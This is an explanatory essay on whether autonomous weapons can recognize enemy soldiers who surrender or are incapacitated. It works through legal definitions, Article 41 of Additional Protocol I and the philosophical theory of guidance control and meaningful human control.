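# Recognizing Surrender and Incapacity: A Test of Whether Autonomous Weapons Respond to Reasons

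## Autonomous weapons and the moment of attack

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The person who launches it knows what kind of thing it will strike, but not which one, or exactly when or where. Old examples include landmines and the guns on warships that fire automatically at incoming missiles.

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons is about whether they can tell civilians from soldiers. A narrower problem concerns the soldiers themselves, because the law of war allows attacks on enemy fighters but forbids them once those fighters surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A rifleman who sees an enemy drop his weapon and raise his hands must hold his fire. If an autonomous weapon encounters the same man hours after launch, there may be no person who sees him surrender.

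### What counts as autonomous

Most writers start from the US Department of Defense's definition. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 policy in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023). This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they could select and engage targets without the operator. The 2012 policy used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new directive drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the edit changes little.

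To engage a target is to attack it, and an engagement is a weapon's attack on one particular target. The word "select" suggests a choice, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of war, describes a matching process in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. Sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, weight, sound or radio emissions, and the weapon strikes when the readings fit a general pattern called the target profile. This does not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, along with the automatic guns that protect ships, the systems that shoot down rockets in front of a tank, and certain loitering munitions, which are explosive drones that circle over an area until they find something to hit. It does not count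 drones that only navigate by themselves, drones that home in on a target a person has already chosen, or software that recommends targets to a human commander.

Diplomats in Geneva have since agreed on a different wording. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 the expert group that runs these talks adopted a report by consensus. According to Aurel Sari's post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, the report describes a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

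The mention of death may exclude very little in practice, although it makes this look narrower than the American text. The criterion is what the system is capable of, and Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a weapon built only to shoot down missiles can kill people when the debris falls on a town. Sari sees a further difficulty in the phrase about components "operating together". In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the part that spots a target and the part that fires may change from one strike to the next, so nobody can list in advance everything that belongs to the weapon.

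In Geneva, the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons told delegates how to tell a class of targets from a specific group, according to an unofficial UN transcript produced by speech-recognition software. If the officers planning an attack have themselves picked out a particular enemy formation, they have determined the group. If they have only named a class, and the system works out which members to engage, the system still counts as autonomous. An earlier draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), stated this more directly: a system does not stop being autonomous because a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. So if an operator enters "armed soldiers" before launch, the machine still selects which soldiers to attack.

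None of these definitions has ended the dispute. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the American ones need an update. The Geneva text is a working description. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reported that on 21 November 2026 states gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Lundgren and Wood think the usual wording is far too broad for most purposes, since it covers both a landmine and a missile-armed drone. They also reject reserving the term for very advanced machines. The British defense ministry once did this by requiring that a system understand "higher-level intent and direction", and declared that it possessed no fully autonomous weapons.

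The broad definition of autonomous weapons is more useful for the problem of surrender. A mine with a pressure fuse and a drone with a neural network have little in common, but either can encounter a soldier after the last human act, by which time he may no longer be a lawful target.

### What people settle before launch

The last human act before the weapon can attack on its own is its activation, or launch. Before then, people load a target profile and set where and for how long the weapon may search. When that time runs out, the weapon returns, switches itself off or destroys itself.

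For a vehicle, the profile might combine a shape, a heat or radar signature, a speed and a direction of travel. People are harder to describe this way, but Sparrow (2015), *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, suggests a method. The weapon would look for an infrared heat source the size of a human body, then for the radar echo of a gun within half a meter of it, and treat any such pair as an enemy soldier. The rule is crude, but a machine could apply it. "Enemy soldier" is a legal and political status that no sensor can measure, so the profile relies on body heat and metal, which in the right place accompany that status often enough to stand in for it. The profile would still wrongly include a farmer with a hunting rifle and miss a soldier who has left his rifle in the truck.

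The patrol area and the time limit are meant to keep such mismatches rare. A commander who knows that a strip of ground holds nothing but enemy trenches can use a rougher profile than one who sends the weapon over farmland. The longer the patrol lasts, the less the people in the area will resemble those he had in mind at launch, as units rotate, medics arrive, villagers come back for their animals, and men get hurt.

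Lawyers disagree about whether an attack by an autonomous weapon begins at activation or only when a particular person or object triggers a strike. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, because humans must make the legal judgments an attack requires, and with an autonomous weapon they can make them only before activation. It finds support in the treaty rules on mines, under which several duties that normally govern attacks apply from the moment a mine is laid, before anyone steps on it. This reading puts a heavy burden on the person who launches the weapon. That person must be satisfied that every strike it could make will be lawful, wherever and whenever it occurs during the patrol and whoever triggers it, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes.

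An operator who watches an autonomous weapon and can call it off can still apply the law after the weapon is activated. According to the ICRC, operators supervise almost all current autonomous weapons in real time. The difficulty is greatest when nobody supervises the weapon.

### The gun crew

Under the principle of distinction, those who fight must direct their attacks at enemy fighters and military objects. They may not attack civilians, except those who take a direct part in the fighting, and then only while they do so. An enemy fighter stops being a lawful target when he becomes *hors de combat* ("out of the fight") through capture, surrender or an incapacitating wound, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The ICRC notes that this change can happen within seconds.

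Suppose an officer releases a loitering munition for an eight-hour patrol over a stretch of front line. Its target profile is armed soldiers. He has good reason to think that only enemy troops are in the area, and after launch no one watches what its sensors pick up. In the third hour an artillery shell lands beside a three-man gun crew. A lies unconscious with his rifle next to him. B throws his rifle away and raises his hands. C runs away, still carrying his rifle. The weapon detects all three men, who are far enough apart that a strike on one would spare the other two.

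When the officer launched the munition, all three men were lawful targets, and he would have been right to say so if asked about this gun crew. Three hours later, C is still a lawful target because he has neither surrendered nor lost the power to fight, but A and B may no longer be attacked. The facts changed after the launch, in a place the officer could not see.

The profile does not capture the difference either. Under Sparrow's rule of heat plus gun, A matches as well as he did before the shell landed, because he is still warm and his rifle is still within half a meter. C matches too. Whether B matches depends on how far he threw his rifle. If it landed a few meters away, the weapon will not attack him, but it would also not attack a soldier who had dropped his rifle to run for a machine gun, and that soldier remains a lawful target. If B's rifle fell at his feet, the weapon will attack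 him even though his hands are in the air.

The officer understands the rule, but he is not there to notice that A and B may not be attacked, while C may. The weapon is there, but its sensors register warmth and metal. One might give it better sensors and a longer list of patterns, including raised hands and motionless bodies. Whether it could detect these signs would be an engineering question, but it would be a philosophical question whether detecting them amounts to responding to the reason for sparing the men.

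This problem attracted little sustained attention for a long time. Sparrow wrote in 2015 that, to his knowledge, his article was the first in-depth treatment of the ethics of surrender recognition by autonomous weapons. Others had raised the subject before him. Marcus Fielding, an officer, flagged it in the *Australian Army Journal* in 2006, and Gary Marchant and colleagues mentioned it in 2011. The military ethicist George Lucas told Sparrow that whether robots could recognize surrender was among the first questions to come up when American military ethics and policy circles began to discuss autonomous weapons. Sparrow reports this recollection in a footnote, and it shows at most that people raised the question early. In his own article, Sparrow granted that in some settings the machines would learn to tell military targets from civilian ones with high accuracy, and asked what would still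 be missing.

### Present use against people

It is hard to establish whether weapons like the one in the example already target soldiers. According to the ICRC, armed forces now use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships rather than people, and mostly where there are no civilians. The ICRC relies on this practice when it asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, arguing that a ban will work best if it comes before such weapons exist. Anti-personnel mines are one large exception under the ICRC's own definition of autonomous weapons. A mine goes off at the presence, proximity or contact of a person, whether that person is advancing, crawling away wounded or walking over to surrender. The ICRC deals with mines separately, as a case that states have already regulated.

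Reports from 2026 make it credible that weapons with autonomous functions are in use in current wars, but they do not identify a particular system that selected and attacked a person by itself. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield but names no system. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, mentions concern about weapons with autonomous capabilities in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and adds that their levels of autonomy differ. As News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) puts it, public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack.

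Part of the uncertainty comes from the technology itself. Under the ICRC's definition, a drone that flies the last stretch on its own toward a man its pilot has marked is not an autonomous weapon, but it is one if its software picked out the man. Both strikes would look much the same to a witness on the ground, and the evidence that separates them is in software settings and mission logs that armies seldom publish. Some of the loitering munitions that the ICRC lists can work in an autonomous mode, but this does not show how often anyone switches that mode on against people.

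In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to a Bloomberg story that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The same story reported that the American military had revised its targeting doctrine in April, and that under the new text the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The official's denial covered only AI, but the department's definition of an autonomous weapon does not mention AI. A munition that matched heat and metal by a fixed rule could therefore meet the definition without being covered by the denial.

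## Who may no longer be attacked

Article 41 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* protects A and B in the gun crew example. The protocol, a treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions of 1949, governs wars between states. The article's first paragraph forbids attacking anyone whom the attacker recognizes as *hors de combat* or who, "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such.

Under the second paragraph, a person has that status if they are in the power of an adverse party, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are unable to defend themselves because of unconsciousness, wounds or sickness. Any one of these grounds is enough, as Umbrello and Wood point out in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status* (2021), so A does not have to signal anything and B does not have to be hurt. In all three cases, the person must also refrain from hostile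 acts and not try to escape.

### What the clauses cover

Lawyers interpreting these clauses often turn to the *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977* (Sandoz, Swinarski and Zimmermann, 1987), a scholarly work that is not binding on courts. Members of the ICRC's delegation to the drafting conference wrote most of it. Jean de Preux wrote the pages on Article 41, and the Case Matrix Network, an online reference service for war crimes lawyers, reproduces many of his remarks.

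A prisoner is plainly in the enemy's power. De Preux may have understood the phrase more broadly, because he wrote that medics and chaplains fall into the enemy's power when the enemy can impose its will on them. A rifleman who surprises an unarmed man at two meters can impose his will on him before formally capturing him, but it is much less clear that a pilot overhead can.

On land, a soldier usually surrenders by laying down his weapon and raising his hands, or by ceasing fire, waving a white flag and coming out of shelter with his hands up. Aircrew waggle their aircraft's wings and open the cockpit if they can. A ship's crew ceases fire and lowers the flag, although the Privy Council, a British court of final appeal, held in 1922 that lowering the flag was not enough if the ship changed course at the same time. DCAF, a Geneva center that works on the governance of armed forces, notes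 in its study of surrender that the law obliges armies to accept a surrender but gives no comprehensive guidance on how soldiers should signal one. American military lawyers teach that the person surrendering must make his intention clear. De Preux wrote that once he has done so without attaching conditions, his enemy cannot cite military necessity to refuse.

Article 41 matters most to a surrendering soldier after he raises his hands but before he is captured, because the rules on prisoners of war do not protect him until then. The Geneva Conventions give the wounded additional protection as soon as they are hurt, unless they go on fighting.

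The Case Matrix Network, following an earlier treatise, defines a "hostile act" as one that shows that the person is still taking part in the battle or directly supporting it. It applies the escape clause only to people who are already in enemy hands or have offered to surrender. If A regains consciousness and starts crawling toward his own lines, he is not escaping from custody, so on this reading he keeps his protection as long as he cannot fight. A lawyer could argue the opposite, because the proviso's wording covers "any of these cases".

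The last paragraph of Article 41 requires captors who cannot evacuate their prisoners, such as a patrol far behind enemy lines, to release them and take all feasible precautions for their safety. A loitering munition can never take prisoners, but given this rule, it would be strange if an attacker could justify killing a man with his hands up on the ground that he could not be taken prisoner.

### What an attacker should have recognized

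Because Article 41 includes the words "should be recognized", an attacker is responsible for what he ought to have seen as well as what he saw. A soldier who shoots a man with raised hands because he did not bother to look has breached the article. He probably has not breached it if thick smoke hid the man's hands from everyone.

The war crime is narrower. Under Article 85(3)(e) of the same treaty, the attacker commits a grave breach only if he makes a person the object of attack "in the knowledge that he is hors de combat". The Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) contains a similar crime. Its elements, listed in Case Matrix Network's *Art. 8(2)(b)(vi) Person hors de combat*, require that the perpetrator was aware of the facts that gave the victim his status. He does not need to know the law, but he must know, for example, that the man was lying unconscious. The legal scholar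 Michael Cottier, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, says the victim need not have given any particular signal if his condition was obvious to the attackers. Umbrello and Wood conclude that a soldier who acts in ignorance can violate Article 41 without committing a crime.

That gap could become the normal case with autonomous weapons. If the munition strikes A, the officer who launched it three hours earlier does not know that A is unconscious, so he lacks the knowledge that the crime requires. Whether his side has breached Article 41 depends on who should have recognized A's condition, which the drafters left open by putting the clause in the passive. If the clause refers only to people who were in a position to see A, there were none. But the circumstances might also include the attacker's decision to send a weapon that nobody would watch, and then he could hardly use the fact that nobody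 saw A as an excuse.

One old case supports the stricter reading. After the Second World War, a British military court tried Helmuth von Ruchteschell, the commander of a German raider, a warship that hunted merchant vessels. The judge advocate, the lawyer who advised the court, said it could convict him even if no signal had reached his ship, as long as he had "deliberately or recklessly avoided any question of surrender" by making it impossible for the other ship to signal. This advice came some thirty years before Article 41 existed, and it concerned a captain who was on the scene. The officer in the gun crew example has not stopped anybody from signaling, but "recklessly" might describe what he did if he knew that men in the area were likely to surrender and sent a weapon that could not detect a surrender.

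### Older rules and the ban on denying quarter

The Hague Regulations of 1907 already forbade killing or wounding an enemy who had "surrendered at discretion", meaning without conditions, after laying down his arms or losing his means of defense. Read literally, this wording does not protect an unconscious man, because he has not surrendered. The ICC's Statute reused the wording in 1998, and Cottier reads it as equivalent to the modern term *hors de combat*.

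The rule is also customary law, which binds states because of their general practice, so it applies even to those that never ratified Additional Protocol I, such as the United States. The ICRC lists it as Rule 47 in its study of customary law and applies it to civil wars too. Sparrow cites the rule and notes that military codes almost everywhere acknowledge it. He adds that treaties mention surrender less often than one would expect, mostly in passing, and thinks this is because the practice is so old and basic.

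Article 40 forbids denial of quarter, which means ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening the enemy with this, or fighting on that basis. Unlike Article 41, it can be violated before anyone has surrendered. A commander breaks it as soon as he gives the order, even if the enemy never learns of it and never tries to surrender. In 1946 a British military court tried the German general Nikolaus von Falkenhorst on a charge of inciting his troops, in an order of October 1942, to refuse quarter to Allied commandos and to kill any they captured. Whether a commander who launches a weapon that cannot recognize surrender is fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors depends on what he knows at launch.

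### Neighboring cases

The protected status has several near neighbors, and it is easy to confuse them with it.

A soldier who runs away has not surrendered. Retreating armies regroup, and a man who drops his rifle to run faster may pick up another the next day. Throwing away a weapon counts as laying down arms only when it shows an intention to stop fighting. On the usual view, an unarmed soldier in good health therefore remains a lawful target, at least as long as no enemy is close enough to capture him, because he may be carrying a message or heading for an armed vehicle.

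A wounded soldier may also remain a lawful target. De Preux wrote that the duty to spare him comes from his inability to defend himself, not from the wound, and that nobody has to hold fire against a wounded man who is shooting or preparing to shoot, however badly he is hurt. For example, a sniper with a shattered leg is still a lawful target while he reloads.

The sleeping soldier is a harder case because the authorities disagree. Umbrello and Wood hold that a soldier knocked unconscious in a fight is protected and one asleep in his barracks is not, and they take this as a sign that lawyers' understanding of the status is not fully coherent. De Preux, however, extended the safeguard to an unarmed soldier whom the enemy surprises in his sleep or on leave. One way to reconcile these views is to consider how close the enemy is. An enemy who surprises a man in bed is near enough to take him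 prisoner, while a man in barracks may be many kilometers from the crew that bombs him.

Court decisions do not settle the matter. The Case Matrix Network lists a passage from the trial of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, under the heading of soldiers on leave. In it, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal found in 2000 that a report of enemy soldiers coming home on leave did not justify an attack. But the judges were examining the general's stated reason for attacking, which is different from finding that each man on the trucks was *hors de combat*.

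Article 42 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* forbids attacking a person parachuting from an aircraft in distress during his descent. If he lands in territory that the enemy controls, the enemy must give him an opportunity to surrender before attacking him, unless he is plainly engaging in a hostile act. De Preux compared the descending airman to a man who has lost consciousness, and presumed that he intends to surrender until he has had a chance to show it. The article expressly excludes airborne troops. A paratrooper may be nearly as helpless as the airman during his descent, but he is entering the battle rather than leaving it.

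Finally, a soldier may only pretend to surrender or to be incapacitated. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting him to believe that the law protects him or someone else, with the intent to betray that belief. Its examples include feigning surrender and feigning a wound. Camouflage, decoys and false information are lawful ruses because they do not exploit the enemy's trust in the rules. A soldier who plays dead so that a patrol will walk past does not violate the article, because he does not use the trick to kill, injure or capture anyone. If he plays dead until the patrol has turned its back, then opens fire and hits someone, he has committed perfidy.

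A soldier who feigns surrender loses his protection when he commits a hostile act. If the enemy then captures him, he is still a prisoner of war, although his captors may put him on trial. His deception does not remove protection from the next soldier who raises his hands, because Article 41 protects each person individually. But it makes the enemy more suspicious of that next soldier, so the ban on perfidy protects people who surrender honestly as much as those who might accept their surrender. An autonomous weapon would have to distinguish honest surrender from feigned surrender.

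Under these rules, the rifle beside A does not affect his protection, but if he wakes and reaches for it, he becomes a lawful target again. B may not know about the munition overhead and may be signaling to infantry across the field, but Article 41 does not require him to address his surrender to the weapon that threatens him. Even if C dropped his rifle and kept running, most lawyers would still consider him a lawful target.

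If a strike on C also injured A, that alone would not breach Article 41. As Umbrello and Wood note, the article forbids making people who are *hors de combat* the object of attack, but they may still be harmed because the battle continues around them.

### Why spare an enemy

Sparrow argues that soldiers should accept surrender because doing so greatly reduces the evils of war. It spares those who give up, as well as soldiers on the winning side who would have died if the losers had fought on. Soldiers who expect to be killed even if they surrender have little reason to stop fighting. Sparrow thinks that saving lives on their own side gives troops an especially strong practical reason to accept surrender and to encourage the expectation that others will too.

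Reciprocity is a related reason for the rule. Soldiers on both sides may need to surrender, so each army gains if both keep it. An army that kills prisoners gives the enemy a motive to do the same.

A soldier who no longer threatens anyone also has a claim of his own not to be killed. The usual justification for killing enemy soldiers is that they threaten you or your side. That justification no longer applies to him, so he has the same claim as anyone else, even if sparing him saved no one else and his own army behaved abominably.

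Autonomous weapons can weaken some of these grounds for sparing B. A side that attacks with a loitering munition risks none of its own people in that encounter, so sparing B saves none of them then. It may still save some later, when the side's infantry has to take the trench. Reciprocity also weakens if one side has few soldiers within the enemy's reach. The claim of a man who no longer threatens anyone is as strong as before, so the case for sparing him depends more on that claim.

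The wounded depend on that claim even when the attacker is a human being. A has made no offer and given nothing up. Soldiers don't choose to fall unconscious, so shooting those who have does not deter others from doing so, although it may make their comrades fight harder to protect them. Sparing A does not shorten the fight either, since he had already stopped fighting. B is healthy and could run back to his rifle in a few seconds, so he is not harmless in the way A is. He is protected because he has promised to stop fighting, and armies have good reason to honor that promise because otherwise nobody would make it.

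The two men have the same legal status, but for different reasons. The attacker has to understand what B means by his gesture, and the law can fairly require B to make it clear. The law cannot require anything of A, so the attacker has to find out what state he is in.

The difficulty is that if A deserves protection simply because he cannot harm anyone, the sleeping soldier seems to deserve it too, and perhaps so do many other soldiers who are helpless for the moment. We cannot distinguish the sleeper by saying he will be back in the fight in the morning, because A may also recover and fight again, and nobody thinks that this makes it acceptable to shoot him on the ground.

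### Soldiers powerless against a machine

Umbrello and Wood propose extending the protection much further than most lawyers do. They argue by cases, focusing on the category of being "in the power of an adverse Party" and on a remark in the Commentary that extends the status to a defenseless adversary even if he has kept his weapons.

In *Tanker*, set during the First Gulf War, a Coalition tank brigade far from civilians and other friendly soldiers comes across a platoon of Iraqi infantry in the desert. The Iraqis have small arms but, as far as the tank crews can tell, no radio and nothing that could damage a tank. They have shown no intention of surrendering. The crews could drive on, disarm them, take them prisoner or kill them without any risk. Umbrello and Wood argue that the Iraqis are already out of the fight, so the crews may not kill them. The crews do not have to take them prisoner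 or feed them. But if ordered to throw down their rifles, the Iraqis must obey or become lawful targets.

*Tanker with Trooper* adds a group of Coalition foot soldiers whom the tanks are escorting. The Iraqis now face an even stronger enemy, but they may be attacked because they can kill the foot soldiers. Umbrello and Wood infer from the difference between the cases that an adversary is *hors de combat* when he is *powerless*, meaning he can do nothing to harm his enemy, rather than merely defenseless. They would amend the Commentary accordingly. This allows them to accept most air and artillery strikes, whose victims often cannot defend themselves but can hurt the infantry the strikes support.

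They then replace the tanks with an autonomous weapon. In *High-Value Target*, a commander sends an autonomous Reaper, a large armed drone, to kill an insurgent leader. On the way it passes over a company of heavily armed enemy fighters, isolated in the hills, whose weapons cannot harm it. Umbrello and Wood hold that for this drone the fighters are, at least arguably, *hors de combat*. In the variant *High-Value Target with SEALs*, the drone supports American special forces who meet the same company while traveling by road. Here the drone may attack the fighters, because they could kill the special forces.

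They conclude that protected status depends on the capabilities of both sides. The same people can therefore be lawful targets for an attacker on one mission and protected persons on the next. An armored ground robot would have to spare some soldiers whom a flimsy one could attack. They therefore argue that no single test will work for all autonomous weapons, or even for one type, and that commanders must be able to change the standard a weapon applies as the situation changes. They claim that the law requires weapons to apply such standards, but not that current weapons could do so.

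Umbrello and Wood raise one serious objection to their own argument. A train carries tanks and crews toward a front that is still far away. The crews cannot fight yet and may be defenseless against an air strike, so the argument seems to protect them, although everyone agrees that the train is a lawful target. Umbrello and Wood admit that they have no direct reply. Instead, they offer a variant in which the enemy has destroyed every strong bridge over a deep river and the train is stuck on the far side. They say the tanks are out of combat for all practical purposes as long as the bridges are fairly certain to stay down.

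The variant helps less than Umbrello and Wood suggest, because it changes whom the soldiers must be unable to harm. The Iraqis in *Tanker* count as powerless because they cannot harm this brigade, while the tank crews in the bridge case count as powerless because they cannot reach the war at all. If being unable to harm the attacker is enough, the crews on the train deserve protection even when the bridges are intact, at least from aircraft they cannot shoot down. If soldiers must be unable to reach the war at all, the Iraqis in the desert are still in the fight, because they can walk for two days and shoot at someone else. Umbrello and Wood would need to say how far into the future, and across how much of the war, a commander must look, and they do not.

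The proviso is also a problem. They say that the Iraqis are out of the fight because they could fire at the tanks all day to no effect. But firing at the enemy is a hostile act even if every bullet bounces off, so any soldier who tested his powerlessness by firing would lose his protection.

The words "in the power of" also fit *High-Value Target* less well than *Tanker*. The tank crews can stop, point their guns and order the Iraqis to drop their rifles. If power means being able to impose one's will, they arguably have it. The drone in the hills can kill the fighters below, but it cannot make them do anything unless it has some way to give them orders and see whether they obey. The Protocol's treatment of parachutists supports this reading. The drafters left paratroopers unprotected in the air, even though they are weakest there and may be unable to harm the aircraft attacking them.

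Philosophers have long argued about the "naked soldier". In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political theorist Michael Walzer collected memoirs by soldiers who could not bring themselves to shoot an enemy in their sights because he was taking a bath or, in George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War, running while holding up his trousers. Walzer thought that killing such a man breaks no rule of war. Later writers have argued that soldiers sometimes ought to spare him. Umbrello and Wood distance themselves from these writers, whose conclusions they find much stricter than their own and liable to prove too much. The Iraqis in their example are dressed, armed and alert, and they are harmless because of the other side's armor. But both arguments rest on the fact that a man poses no threat now, and both face the objection that he will pose one later.

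On the usual legal view, none of these people has protection. An army may attack enemy soldiers at any time, with overwhelming force and without warning, until they surrender, fall into its hands or become incapacitated. It has no general duty to capture a soldier it could kill. Opponents of this view read the Protocol's limits on unnecessary suffering together with Article 41 as a ban on killing soldiers who are completely at one's mercy. *Targeting people*, a 2019 policy note by Maya Brehm for the British weapons campaign group Article 36, described this "kill or capture" controversy as unresolved. Umbrello and Wood themselves say that the soldiers in *Tanker* need not count as *hors de combat* and that reasonable people will continue to disagree. The usual view seems the better reading of current law, mainly because states have fought this way for as long as they have had artillery and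 aircraft.

Their conclusion about commanders could hold even if the rest of their argument fails. They compare the battle to take the Iraqi city of Mosul from the Islamic State with the task of holding it afterward. During the assault, troops may treat enemy fighters as still in combat unless they are surrendering or badly hurt. Once the city has fallen, arguably everyone in it is in the power of the force that holds it, and districts can change hands from one day to the next. The usual view does not count everyone there as being in that force's power, but it raises the same problem on a smaller scale. If infantry overruns the gun crew's position in the fourth hour and takes C prisoner, C becomes *hors de combat* without dropping to the ground or raising his hands. His body is as warm as before, and a confiscated rifle may be lying within half a meter of him, so someone would have to send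 the munition an update that the trench has been captured.

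## What it means for a weapon to respond to a reason

If the officer in the gun crew example had been standing in front of B, he would have seen the raised hands and treated them as a reason not to fire. Philosophers who study moral responsibility have described this ability in people in some detail, and others have adapted their account to machines that people use. The adapted account provides a test for autonomous weapons, which a munition with a fixed target profile fails.

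### Guidance control

We don't usually blame people for what they do under hypnosis or because of a severe phobia, although their own brains produce the movements. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza (1998) describe the kind of control these people lack, which they call guidance control. A person has guidance control over an action when the mechanism that produces it is the person's own and is moderately responsive to reasons. A mechanism is whatever process leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible craving.

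Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, distinguishes guidance control from regulative control, which means having real access to alternatives, and holds that responsibility needs only guidance control. This makes the account easier to apply to machines, because we can ask how a munition would have behaved in other circumstances without deciding whether it has free will.

Responsiveness to reasons consists of receptivity, the capacity to recognize reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on the reasons one recognizes. To test whether a mechanism is receptive, we keep it the same and vary the circumstances. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini 2008) gives the example of someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. Suppose he would have recognized a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but not a price of $6 million. He has some receptivity,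 but he has not understood what was wrong with $5 million. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require regular receptivity. The cases in which a person recognizes reasons must form a pattern that an outsider who knew the person's values and beliefs could understand, and some of the reasons must be moral.

They require much less reactivity. The same mechanism need only lead the person, in one possible scenario, to recognize a sufficient reason to act differently and to act on it. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, describe Marcia, who is depressed and leaves a friend stranded at the airport after promising to pick him up. She knows she ought to go. She would have left her apartment if it had been on fire, so her mechanism can react to reasons, and she bears some responsibility for staying home.

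Fischer and Ravizza require so little reactivity because they think it is "all of a piece", meaning that if a mechanism can react to one reason to act differently, it can react to any of them. On this view, someone who can get up to escape a fire can also get up to keep a promise. They do not make the same claim about receptivity, since a person may understand financial reasons but fail to see that an act's cruelty is a reason against it. A stricter standard for reactivity would also excuse too many people. Coates and Swenson contrast Marcia with Thomas, who remembers his promise but stays at home to watch a favorite movie. We blame Thomas because he recognized a reason and ignored it. If people were responsible only when they reliably acted on the reasons they recognized, we could hardly blame anyone for knowingly doing wrong.

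Many critics reject the "all of a piece" claim, and the philosopher Michael McKenna has suggested requiring more than one scenario. Coates and Swenson take no side on this, but they argue that responsiveness comes in degrees. Marcia's situation would have to change far more than Thomas's for her to get up, so she is less to blame.

The mechanism must also be the person's own. According to Fischer, people make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, usually as they grow up. They come to believe that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them, for instance with blame. Someone who acts because he was brainwashed does not meet this condition, even if he responds to reasons. People who hand a decision over to a device still do. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of someone who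 settles an important matter by tossing a coin. He knows the result is random, so he must answer for it himself.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it stands for the principle that people, rather than computers, should control decisions about lethal force and remain morally responsible for them. Many states and scholars accepted the principle, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argued that neither policy-makers nor designers had a detailed theory of what it meant, so they developed one based on guidance control.

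They did so by extending the mechanism beyond a single person's mind. If an officer launches a munition, the process that leads to the explosion begins with his deliberation and continues through the munition's sensors and software. This whole process has to respond to reasons. Their version of reasons-responsiveness, the tracking condition, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.

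Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the idea of tracking from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to explain knowledge. For Nozick, someone who knows something would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. They give the example of a television viewer who sees Roger Federer about to beat Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon and switches off, sure that Federer is the champion. But rain had interrupted the match, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final instead. When play resumed, Federer did win. The viewer's belief is true, but he does not know that Federer won, because he would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

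Software can go wrong in the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies and seemed to get every picture right. It was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves and none of the huskies, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

Applied to the gun crew, this means comparing two versions of the third hour that differ only in whether B has surrendered. A system that tracks his surrender holds its fire if he has surrendered and can still attack him if he has not. A munition that never attacked anyone would also spare B, but not because he had surrendered. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system need not be perfect and that people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, but they do not say how high it should be.

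The ownership requirement becomes the tracing condition. At least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately blame him for these effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver cannot control his car when he crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. If someone secretly drugged his tea, we trace responsibility for the crash to that person instead.

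The tracing condition requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility, but poor training leads them to overestimate the weapon. None of these people satisfies the condition, even though they intend no harm.

### Proximal and distal reasons

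An action usually has many reasons behind it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2020) proposed ranking these reasons on a "proximity scale" (examined in Veluwenkamp 2022). In their example, a driver steers right to leave the highway because she wants to get home and go to bed early so that she can do well at work. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to steer right, are usually simpler and closer in time to the act. Distal reasons, such as the plan to get home safely, are further back and include general goals, values and norms. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio want autonomous systems to respond to both. A car that follows every turn of the wheel responds to its driver's proximal intentions even when she is about to hit a truck, which would defeat her plan to get home safely.

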